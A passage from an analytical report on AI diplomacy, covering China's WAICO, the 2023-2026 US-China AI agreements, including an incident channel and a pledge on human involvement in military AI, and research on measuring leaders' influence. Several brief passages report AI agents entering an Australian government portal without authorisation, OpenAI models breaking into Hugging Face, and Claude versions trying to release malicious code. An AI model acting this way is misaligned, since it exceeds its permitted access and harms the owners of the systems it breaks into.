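Governments had promised in September 2024 to create a UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI, so China knew they were coming when it proposed a body outside the UN. The proposal also departed from Xi's own initiative, which had placed discussion of a new institution within the UN framework.

Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His approval is weak evidence that WAICO is not a threat, because a secretary-general has strong reason to keep a large member state close to the UN, especially while the United States is boycotting part of the UN's work.

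The division of labour is better evidence. Neither the UN panel nor the dialogue trains officials or provides technology, so WAICO would add something if it delivered these. Countries can join WAICO without giving up their place in the UN dialogue, which had already met, with all 193 member states invited, before anyone signed in Shanghai.

Standards are a more likely source of conflict. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already works on standards and tests for AI. If thirty-eight governments first agreed on a position in Shanghai, they could speed up that work by bringing a common proposal, or make it harder by refusing to compromise.

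Governments also have limited attention. Somebody will have to argue for renewing the UN dialogue's mandate after its meeting in May 2027, and governments that have another forum may not try very hard to save it. China could remove much of this worry by leading the campaign for renewal and persuading WAICO's members to support it.

Several participants in the same discussion feared that WAICO and Pax Silica together would make AI governance look like a choice between two camps. If joining either one comes to signal loyalty, governments will find it harder to judge proposals at the UN on their merits. The two groups shared few members in July, which suggests that this was already happening, although Kazakhstan belonged to both.

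Xi qualifies as an entrepreneur because no other government was about to found an organisation like the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He has not so far been a spoiler at the UN, because WAICO has not blocked or weakened any agreement that others were ready to make. The United States has done more to limit the UN's role.

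## AI agreements between the American and Chinese presidents, 2023 to 2026

Xi founded the World AI Cooperation Organization without the United States, but he has also discussed AI in person with two American presidents. He and Joe Biden discussed it in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after their governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. Three years later, in Shenzhen, Xi and Donald Trump agreed, by the American account, that no major military action should begin without a human being involved. In the same weeks, Trump told other governments that he would accept no global rules on AI.

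### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden's main aim at Woodside was to steady a relationship that had nearly broken down. China had cut off most high-level military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The two presidents restored the military contacts and agreed to act against the fentanyl trade. AI came third on the list of results Biden gave the press. The South China Morning Post had reported a few days earlier that Biden and Xi would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they agreed only that their officials would discuss the risks of advanced AI.

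Biden could promise talks with almost no political risk at home, but he had little room to offer more. His approval rating was around 40 percent, he faced an election within a year, and both parties in Congress wanted a hard line on China.

The officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation consisted largely of technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, while the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies. Each government published its own summary. The two sides had wanted to discuss different things, and a president's personal backing was not enough to get them to agree on a subject.

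### What Biden could still promise in Lima

Biden and Xi met again at the APEC summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Kamala Harris lost the presidential election to Trump. They affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published this.

The United States had already adopted the nuclear policy in a 2022 strategy review, and Britain and France had made similar promises. American officials had been urging China and Russia to do the same, so only Xi was making a new commitment. Even one sentence from him was notable because China had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

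A president with nine weeks left can ignore the next election, state what his government already does and get a statement in return from a leader who is staying in office. But he cannot bind his successor, and nobody will believe his promises of money, laws or further meetings. If Biden had set a date for a second round of talks in Geneva, Trump's officials could have stayed away. The Lima statement avoided this problem because it required no further action. In December Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence act, which gave the American commitment a firmer basis than Biden's word.

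The statement, however, includes no means of verification. Outsiders cannot see how far a country's nuclear officers rely on software. The two governments also did not define "control", so giving a commander two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation might satisfy the wording. Xi gave up nothing that he is known to have wanted, which may be why he was willing to make an agreement with a president who was about to leave office.

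### Beijing in May

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing on 14 May. According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), they discussed working together on shared AI safety standards but signed nothing. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that the presidents had not discussed export controls on chips.

The two governments announced mostly economic results. They created one board to manage trade in goods that neither considers sensitive and another to discuss investment. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) also records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Xi has continued to promote. The phrase suits him because it presents China and the United States as powers of equal rank.

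Unlike the Beijing meeting four months earlier, the Washington meeting produced an agreement on AI. The comparison is useful because the meetings were otherwise similar. The same two presidents took part, on similarly good terms, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple were present at both.

### The Dialogue and the incident channel

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Economic officials from the two countries had met in New York the weekend before to prepare for it. At that meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of possible threats.

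The White House published the outcome late on Friday night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, and would hold the next exchange by November. They had also agreed to set up a channel for SI incidents.

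Greer had given a different impression a few hours earlier, at the close of the visit. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI dialogue existed but that there were "no specific new AI developments". No official has publicly explained the discrepancy, but the timetable suggests a reason. Bessent and his Chinese counterparts had done most of the work the previous weekend, so someone looking for news from the presidents' own meeting could fairly report none. The fact sheet's phrase "next exchange" supports this explanation, since it implies that the New York talks had been the first. Greer was also responsible for trade, not AI. In addition, the governments had agreed to establish the channel but had not yet done so, so one official could describe it as an agreement and another as work in progress.

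A channel of this kind would be most useful when a government cannot tell an accident from an attack. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article republished by ChinaTechNews, reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation in June 2026. If an American model got into the control system of a Chinese power grid in the same way, Beijing might suspect American intelligence. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it.

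An American official compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but the new channel's purpose is so far less well defined. In 1963 both governments knew what the hotline was for, because they had nearly gone to war over Cuba the year before. Berkowitz pointed out that it is unclear what sort of incident would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the original American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, but the fact sheet gives no definition. Either government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how capable its newest models were.

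### A new name that only one side uses

The White House also announced that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Trump had been promoting the new name all month because he thought "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. On 29 September he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use the name. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The official term therefore covers all AI, including spam filters, although researchers have long used "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people.

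China's published accounts neither mention an agreement on the new name nor use it. The State Council, China's cabinet, called the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also referred only to AI, as did Vice-President Han Zheng when he addressed the UN that weekend. Xi may have told Trump that the Americans could use whatever name they liked, and the White House may then have reported this as an agreement. Trump's reason for the change hardly applies in Chinese, because the first half of the Chinese term for AI, *rengong*, mainly suggests something made by human work.

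The name "superintelligence" matters a little because it makes American statements harder to interpret. After the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported Trump saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. They may have talked about AI in general, though many people would take the statement to mean machines beyond human ability.

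### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026, from Reuters).

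The first of those statements, read literally, covers every military decision in which AI plays a part, down to a drone's choice of route. The second covers only major actions, and Bessent again spoke of a "major military operation" later in the interview. The presidents more likely meant the narrower version, since neither army would want a person to approve each step its software takes. But nobody has defined "major", so it is unclear whether an automated cyberattack would count, though an automatic response to incoming missiles surely would.

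The Shenzhen agreement covers many more weapons than the Lima statement but requires a smaller human role. In Lima the presidents required human control over a decision, whereas in Shenzhen, if Bessent's wording is exact, they required only that a human be involved. The United States may not have promised anything new, because a Pentagon directive revised in 2023 already called for appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

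The evidence is also weaker than for Lima. Bessent said "when it says" about the agreement, as if referring to a written text, but none has become public. BigGo Finance, an aggregator, wrote that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but that phrase may describe the same agreement and is not good evidence of a further deal.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
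| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | published | published, with the same commitment |
| Regular talks (Washington, September 2026) | "SI Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (Washington) | both agreed to establish it | both agreed to establish it |
| The name "super intelligence" (Washington) | both agreed to use it | not mentioned |
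| Military crisis communications (Washington) | work to speed up | both sides to sign a memorandum |
| Human involvement in major military action (Shenzhen, November 2026) | announced by Bessent in an interview | no public confirmation known |

The memorandum on crisis communications covers the two armed forces in general, not AI. It is known from the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called light on details. Apart from the memorandum and the name, the two governments' accounts of the Washington results match closely, so the evidence for the Dialogue and the channel is stronger than for anything from Shenzhen.

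### Has the Dialogue met?

It is unclear whether the Dialogue held its November exchange. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the Dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Korea Times had suggested in September that "next exchange" might just mean the presidents' meeting. If so, the exchange took place within an hour that also had to cover tariffs, farm goods, Iran and oil.

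Public reports give no date, participants or agenda for a separate session on AI. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the trade board had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November and that its agriculture working group would meet soon (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Governments usually publicise meetings that go well, so the silence suggests that the AI talks are further behind than the trade talks. But security officials may have met privately, which would be reasonable given the subject.

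If the exchange on testing takes place, it will go further than anything Sunak arranged, because China did not join the testing arrangement at Bletchley.

### Yes to Xi, no to the United Nations

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and received Xi at the White House two days later. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he also attacked "globalist regulation" at the APEC summit. His administration sees no contradiction between the meetings and the speeches. After the Washington visit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue on superintelligence but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

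The distinction makes sense because Trump can veto any wording in a negotiation between two presidents, while the General Assembly can outvote him, as it did over the scientific panel. The Dialogue also has no permanent staff who might try to widen its remit. Only China has companies that come close to the American frontier, so an agreement with Xi covers most of the models that Washington worries about. Trump would gain much less from a promise by a government with no such companies.

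None of the agreements with Xi limits what American companies may develop. The Dialogue and the channel score barely above 0 on the opening section's scale of AI rules, and the Shenzhen agreement restrains armies, not developers. Trump said in September that he would leave the regulation of AI "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main safeguard. He has refused to accept limits on American development from anyone, including Xi. His decisions clearly also depended on who the other party was, because he refused the Paris statement of 2025, which set no limits either.

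Dialogue may become harder to distinguish from governance. If American and Chinese officials settle on similar tests for new models, companies in both countries will have strong reasons to design for those tests, and everyone else will be using models that passed them. The two governments would in effect have set a global standard. A UN panel that summarises research at least includes scientists from other countries, but it has much less power.

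On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed another agreement of this type, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord suggests that Trump will accept safety measures if they are voluntary and he has arranged them himself.

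### Friendship and votes

Trump likes to deal with other leaders in person, and he and Xi went out of their way to show affection. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Ng reported that Trump told Xi their countries would stay out of trouble while they were both in charge. Trump's preference for meeting in person helps explain why the two planned four meetings in one year, each of which gave officials a deadline, but it does not explain the agreements very well. The presidents were just as friendly in May, when they agreed on nothing about AI. Biden once called Xi a dictator a few hours after meeting him, yet he got a more exact statement from him in Lima.

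The midterm elections of 3 November explain even less. The White House released the incident channel just before midnight on a Friday, among items on coal and tariffs, which was an unlikely way to court voters. Most Americans were worried about AI by then, so Trump could have promoted the channel much more if he had wanted it to win votes. He instead called warnings about human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The Republicans then lost badly, and he made the military agreement two weeks later, too late to affect the vote. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thought that a deal on farm goods could help Trump in agricultural states after those losses, but did not suggest that a deal on AI would.

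### Alarm at new models

Between the Beijing and Washington meetings, OpenAI models broke into the Hugging Face platform and versions of Claude tried to release malicious code. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would slow down. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in the week of the summit, OpenAI asked governments and critical infrastructure operators to set up secure channels for reporting threats. When the same two presidents met in Washington, there was stronger evidence than in May that a model could cause an international incident.

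This is the best explanation for why the September agreement took the form of an incident channel. It fits Trump's own conduct less well, because in the same weeks he was dismissing the most serious warnings and said he was reluctant to add guardrails. Chinese officials and state media at first described Amodei's call for a slower pace as fearmongering meant to preserve the American lead, though their tone softened before the visit. A leader can want a telephone line for accidents while thinking that talk of extinction is nonsense. More probably, though, the alarm influenced Trump's officials, and he let them act on it.

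The alarm also cannot explain why AI first came onto the agenda. The presidents had discussed safety standards in May, before the summer's accidents, and Biden had raised the subject with Xi in 2023.

### Bessent as the go-between

Bessent pressed for the channel in New York, explained the Dialogue's purpose in November and announced the military agreement. Treasury secretaries don't usually do this work. He seems to have taken it on because he was already leading the economic talks with China, the most regular contact between the two governments. In John Kingdon's terms, the accidents opened a policy window, and Bessent had a proposal ready and a meeting at which to present it.

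Bessent presents the policy differently from his colleagues. In his New York speech he said that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced, while Kratsios mainly stressed the limits of dialogue after the Washington visit. Foreign governments hear both messages, as they heard two American positions before the Bonn summit of 1978. But Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He had taken part in the Paris Call meeting ten days earlier without signing Macron's text.

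Bessent may well have shaped the content of these agreements more than Trump did. Trump still had to accept them, and he could have stopped the work after New York, but he approved it and added the name.

### A president known as hard on China

Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 is the usual example of a leader whose reputation for toughness protects him when he makes peace, an idea researchers have tested in experiments. Trump might enjoy similar protection, because he escalated a trade war with China in 2025 and few Americans would suspect him of wanting to please Beijing. But the AI terms were so mild that he hardly needed it. Biden, whose reputation for toughness was much weaker, had agreed to AI talks with Xi a year before an election and suffered no visible political damage.

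The criticism that followed the Washington summit also does not fit this explanation. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained that the outcome did not meet the moment, meaning that Trump had agreed to too little. Trump's reputation for toughness probably helped him more when he let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, since Republicans would have fiercely attacked a Democratic president for doing so.

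Any recent American president would probably have talked to Xi about AI. Presidents from both parties have done so, with similar results, and Harris would very likely have continued what Biden began. It is less certain that she would have kept the talks so separate from the work of other governments. Trump is much more responsible for that separation than for the talks themselves.

### Chips three days before Shenzhen

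On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy with a licence. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but very few had arrived by July. Stan reported in September that Chinese customs were blocking the chips. Bessent attributed the lack of orders to China's wish to build its own.

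Biden's administration tightened chip controls four weeks before the Woodside meeting and again two weeks after the one in Lima. Two American presidents with very different manners both restricted China's access to chips around the time they discussed AI safety with Xi, which suggests that rivalry between the countries limited how far either president could bargain.

The restrictions also removed the most obvious incentive the United States could offer China for a safety agreement. China wants chips, and the United States could in principle offer some in return for inspections or shared test results. Keeping chips out of the safety talks limited them to what each side would give without getting anything in return. *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a former Trump administration official who told Politico before the Washington visit that "There isn't a deal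 to be had on AI".

Trump's departments disagreed about how far to restrict China. Bessent had spoken openly of the Treasury's differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chips. After Shenzhen he played them down and said everyone was committed to following the president's instructions. The Treasury leads the talks with China while Commerce writes the export rules, so either can make the other's work harder. Trump cannot tell Xi that this disagreement limits what he can concede, as American negotiators once said of the Senate, because both secretaries work for him.

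Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 to establish government talks on AI. American and Chinese officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. When the presidents met in Lima that November, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The agreements leave some other disputes unaddressed. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation (training a model on a better model's answers to copy its abilities), and China denies it. Before the Washington visit, the Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed distillation alongside chips and military risks. Of the three, only military risks have led to an agreement.

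### The fourth meeting, in Miami

Trump will host the G20 summit at his golf club in Miami in mid-December, and he and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 there. They still have to settle the tariff cuts they have discussed since May and decide what happens when their trade truce expires on 10 January. These trade issues will probably take up most of the meeting. Neither government has announced any AI items for the agenda.

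The wider G20 is unlikely to add anything on AI, because Washington has asked the group not to govern it. Patrick (2026) reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that American officials had thinned out the summit's agenda by July and were treating Miami largely as a setting for the two presidents. The most useful results for AI would be modest, such as a date for the Dialogue, a definition of an incident, or the names of the officials who would answer calls on the new channel. Bessent and his counterparts could agree on all three without the presidents, and the channel will need these details to outlast Trump's term.

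## How to tell a leader's influence from other causes

A country's policy can change after a new leader takes office without the leader causing the change, because the forces that shape policy also affect who becomes leader. For example, the United States refused to sign the Paris statement on AI three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. But the voters, party activists and investors who helped him win also had views on AI and on international bodies, and they might have got the same refusal from another Republican.

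Comparing policy before and after a change of leader can exaggerate leaders' influence, but it can also hide it. For example, if a party replaces its leader with someone who thinks the same way, policy will stay the same even if each leader had complete control over it.

Economists and political scientists have found several ways to reduce this problem in studies of economic growth, peace-making and votes at the United Nations. There have been only four AI summits, too few for a similar study, but the earlier studies help to show which comparisons are worth making.

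### Leaders who left by accident

To test whether leaders affect economic growth, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident. They needed changes of leader whose timing was unrelated to the state of the country. Elections were unsuitable because the economy can affect who wins. American presidents, for example, are more likely to win re-election in a boom. Among 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with usable data. They excluded assassinations because unrest may lead to both a killing and a slump.

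For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. Growth goes up and down anyway, so they asked whether it changed more around these deaths than it normally does. If leaders make no difference, the variance of the change is 2σ²/T, where σ² is the normal variance of yearly growth and T is the number of years on each side. If leaders do make a difference, the variance is larger:

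2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Here θ is the extra growth from a leader one standard deviation better than average, and ρ is the correlation between a leader's quality and their successor's.

Jones and Olken found that the variance of economic growth around leaders' deaths was 31 percent higher than normal. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, this implies that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is a large effect. Growth did not rise or fall on average, because some countries lost good leaders and others lost bad ones. China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 percent after his death. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the test with dates five and six years before the actual deaths and found nothing unusual.

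The term (1 − ρ) is the most useful part of the formula for diplomacy. If each leader exactly resembled the last, ρ would be 1, the term would be zero, and the study would find no effect however powerful leaders were. If ρ were 0.5, the same data would imply a θ of about 2.1 points instead of 1.5. A change of leader therefore shows only the combined effect of a leader's power over policy and the gap between that leader and the likely replacement.

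Jones and Olken found that leaders had a strong effect on economic growth in autocracies, especially those without parties or a legislature, but could not detect one in democracies. The result for democracies is a better guide to AI laws than to summit declarations. Growth depends on laws, budgets and central banks, which elected leaders only partly control, whereas a president can sign a declaration without asking anyone. Elected leaders, and not only Xi Jinping, may therefore matter to AI diplomacy.

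The study found no unusual changes in wars, but wars are rare, so 57 leaders' deaths may have been too few to reveal any. It also shows that leaders matter in general but doesn't establish which of the 57 did, so even the contrast between Mao's China and what followed could be a coincidence.

No leader in the AI cases has died in office, and the nearest equivalents are two who left for reasons unrelated to AI. Fumio Kishida resigned as Japan's prime minister in 2024 after a scandal over party funds, and Yoon Suk Yeol was removed as South Korea's president in 2025 for declaring martial law. Both countries' AI diplomacy went on much as before. In Japan this is weak evidence that the leader had little influence, since Kishida's own party chose his successors. South Korea is more informative because the presidency passed to the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung. Either a South Korean president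 has little influence over AI diplomacy, or Lee happened to want much the same as Yoon.

### New leaders with new supporters

Most leaders leave through elections, party revolts or coups, so researchers have much more data on these cases. Smith (2016) found in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly* that a country is more likely to shift its position relative to the United States after a change of leader, especially if it is an autocracy whose ruler depends on a small group. Such a ruler votes at the UN as his few supporters wish, and when he leaves, another small group with different interests often takes over.

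Leeds and Mattes (2022) made a related argument about all kinds of government in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*. They expect foreign policy to change when a new leader represents different parts of society from the old one. Their book covers changes of leader from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*, and looks at alliances, trade and economic sanctions as well as UN votes. They found that democracies' foreign policy is more consistent than other countries', although commentators since Alexis de Tocqueville have worried that it is less so. Mattes (2023), in *Book Talk*, discussed what this means for the United States, where Barack Obama, Trump and Joe Biden came to power with very different supporters.

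These changes of leader were not random, so the comparison is less reliable than one based on leaders' deaths. A war or a recession can both bring a new coalition to power and force a change of policy. The theory also attributes policy mostly to a leader's supporters. If Trump refuses AI texts because of the people who elected him, a successor with the same supporters will refuse them too.

By this standard, the American reversal on AI between 2024 and 2025 was unusually sharp for a democracy, perhaps partly because the subject was new. A president who leaves an old alliance upsets soldiers, officials and companies that have relied on it for decades, but hardly anyone yet relied on the AI declarations.

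### What a reputation or a visit is worth at home

An experiment can avoid the selection problem because the researcher invents the leader. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the old saying that only Richard Nixon could go to China this way. They explain the experiment in *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020). In the spring of 2017, 1,200 American adults read about a fictional president in 2027 in a dispute with China over the Arctic. The text randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that he withdrew troops and cancelled exercises, and the others read that he left things as they were.

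Withdrawing the troops raised disapproval by 35.4 percentage points if the president was a dove, but by only 12 if he was a hawk. When respondents then read that China had responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost some. Respondents thought a hawk who made peace was more likely to be acting in the national interest, and saw him as a moderate. In a second survey, of 1,455 people in 2019, respondents were warier of making peace if the foreign leader was a hawk, because they doubted he would keep his word.

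"Hawk" here means someone who generally prefers force or threats. In the opening section, it meant a leader who accepts fewer agreements than his own country would, which could include a mild-mannered prime minister. The experiment also measured approval rather than agreements, and it told every respondent exactly what the president had done, whereas few real voters know what an AI declaration says.

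Michael Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leader does, so they use his reputation to judge whether a concession is wise. The senior officials who can remove an autocrat are usually well informed already, so they don't need this shortcut. In an autocracy, a dove is therefore more likely than a hawk to make peace, because he wants to and voters cannot stop him. Besides Reagan and Gorbachev, the paper examines Menachem Begin, an elected hawk in Israel, and Anwar Sadat, an unelected dove in Egypt, who made peace in the late 1970s. Two pairs of leaders can illustrate a theory but are too few to establish it, and Goldfien chose cases in which peace was made.

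On this theory, an AI agreement would be most likely between an American president with a hard reputation and a Chinese leader who wants the agreement. Trump has the reputation, but it would matter only for an agreement that required more of Americans than the ones he has made with Xi. Even then, it might not help. The formal model of *In the Shadow of Elections* implies that a hard reputation is an advantage only if voters judge leaders in certain ways. It also implies that Schelling's claim that a negotiator gains from strict limits at home depends on how voters judge leaders.

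Leaders may also value diplomacy because it discourages opponents at home. In *State Visits and Leader Survival*, Malis and Smith (2020) studied meetings between American presidents and foreign leaders, in the United States and abroad, from 1960 to 2013. After such a meeting, the foreign leader's risk of losing office was 50 to 70 percent lower. Malis and Smith argue that the meeting signals that the leader is secure, because a president's time is valuable and he hopes for something in return later, so he will not spend it on a leader who is about to fall. Opponents at home then conclude that the leader is safer than they thought and decide against a challenge.

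If this is right, though, presidents tend to meet leaders who would have survived anyway. Malis and Smith controlled for publicly visible signs of strength, but they also assume that American officials know things the public does not. Controls for public information cannot remove the effect of that private knowledge. Some of the 50 to 70 percent may therefore reflect good American intelligence about which leaders were already safe.

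In Malis and Smith's data, foreign leaders give the US friendlier UN votes and buy American exports in return for meetings with the US president. Emmanuel Macron similarly changed the date, guest list and agenda of the Évian summit to get Trump to come. He wasn't trying to stay in office, because the constitution bars him from the 2027 election. A summit with many guests is probably also a weaker signal of US support than a private visit, and Rishi Sunak lost power eight months after hosting the Bletchley summit.

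### The advantages of the host

Heads of government influence AI diplomacy most visibly when they host a summit. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006), political scientist Jonas Tallberg sets out a theory of how chairing a negotiation gives influence. He begins with why governments want a chair. Dozens of parties with different proposals struggle to agree even on what to discuss. Each also hides how much it would concede, so talks can fail even when there is a deal everyone would accept. Governments therefore let a chair manage the agenda, look for compromises and speak for the group.

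Governments tell the chair in confidence what they could accept, so the chair knows more than any of them about which deals are possible. The chair also controls procedure: the order of business, the number of meetings, who speaks, and often the single draft that everyone works from. Tallberg expects chairs to use this knowledge and control for their own ends as well as the group's. Where the chair rotates, governments tolerate this because their own turn will come. The chair has less room to pursue its own ends when every party must agree, since one objection can stop a proposal.

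The host of an AI summit can publish a statement without every government's signature, so the host has to decide whose signature is worth a concession. Macron published the Paris statement without the United States, and Narendra Modi left much of its content out of the New Delhi statement to get American support. A G7 host has less choice because all seven leaders have to agree.

Tallberg's theory applies to whoever holds the chair. A text that matches the host's wishes shows that hosting brings influence, but another leader of the same country would have had that influence too. South Korea wanted innovation on the agenda because of its chip industry, and India wanted access because it needs computing power. Evidence of a leader's own influence has to come from a choice that the country's usual interests do not explain, such as Sunak's invitation to China.

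The best evidence that hosting matters comes from climate talks. The UN summit in Copenhagen broke down in 2009, but governments reached agreement in Cancún a year later. *The 'power of process'*, an article comparing the two meetings, argues that the countries' power and interests had hardly changed, and that much of the difference in outcome came from how the host government and the UN ran the talks. The comparison may not isolate the effect of hosting, because the delegates in Cancún had just been through a failure and knew the damage another would do.

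Bletchley is easier to compare with Seoul than with Paris, because the American presidency changed hands before the Paris summit. Bletchley and Seoul were six months apart, Biden was president throughout, and Sunak hosted the first and co-hosted the second. South Korea added innovation and inclusion to the themes, yet the companies' safety promises were more specific in Seoul than at Bletchley. A new host can thus broaden a summit without weakening its work on safety, so the wider agenda in Paris does not by itself explain the short safety paragraph there.

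### Does diplomacy need entrepreneurs?

Andrew Moravcsik doubts that entrepreneurs often make a difference. Most scholars believed that senior officials of international organisations decisively influence negotiations by proposing, mediating and rallying support. In *A New Statecraft?* (1998), Moravcsik objected that the studies behind this belief were mostly anecdotes, without a clear theory or any comparison with cases where nobody intervened. In an article the following year, he tested the belief on the European Union and found that such influence was very rare, because there were nearly always plenty of other people who would have started, mediated or promoted a negotiation if one had not.

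He found exceptions where the obstacle was domestic. In the mid-1980s, for example, someone had to bring national bureaucracies and multinational companies together behind the Single European Act, which was meant to complete the common market.

Moravcsik was writing about officials such as those of the European Commission, who have no army or treasury, and about governments that meet every week. Heads of government have more to offer, and in 2023 no established forum on AI included both the United States and China. His argument is therefore weaker for the first summit, at Bletchley, than for later ones. Nobody competed with Britain to host it, but France, India and Switzerland all volunteered afterwards, so willingness to host a later summit deserves little credit.

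His exception may also fit Bletchley, since Sunak recalled that the resistance to his summit came from inside the British government. It fits the American talks with China in 2026 too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could have found foreign counterparts to talk to at any time, but he needed his own president's permission, and the summer's accidents made it easier to get.

### Power, industry, voters and technology

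Anyone who credits a leader with an AI agreement has to consider four other explanations, and each of them explains something well.

National power explains what governments ask for. The United States has most of the frontier companies and would bear most of the burden of a global rule, while countries without such companies want access to the models. On this view, presidents and prime ministers mainly express their country's position in the market. American policy supports this, since Biden and Trump both kept the testing of American models under American control, tightened controls on chip exports, and talked to Xi. But power changes slowly, so it does not easily explain why American policy towards multilateral texts changed within eleven months.

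Industry pressure explains why the texts are so mild. The companies own the models and employ most of the people who understand them, so a government that wants to learn about a model needs their cooperation. From Bletchley to the Paris Call, no text set a penalty or a common limit on how dangerous a model may be. Sunak, Yoon, Macron and Modi had little in common, yet all of them stopped at voluntary promises, so a condition all four faced is a better explanation than anyone's personality. But industry pressure cannot explain a leader's choice when companies disagree. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for a slower pace and the head of Nvidia opposed them, so Trump could have had important companies on his side either way.

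The effect of public opinion is harder to see, because leaders may avoid any agreement that they expect voters to punish. Public opinion probably helps explain why the G7 leaders could agree at Évian on protecting children, which few voters oppose. It doesn't explain Trump's refusals well, since most Americans wanted more regulation of AI than he did. He could probably go against them because few people vote on the basis of a summit declaration, which leaves leaders a great deal of freedom on such texts. They would have less if an agreement raised prices or closed a popular service.

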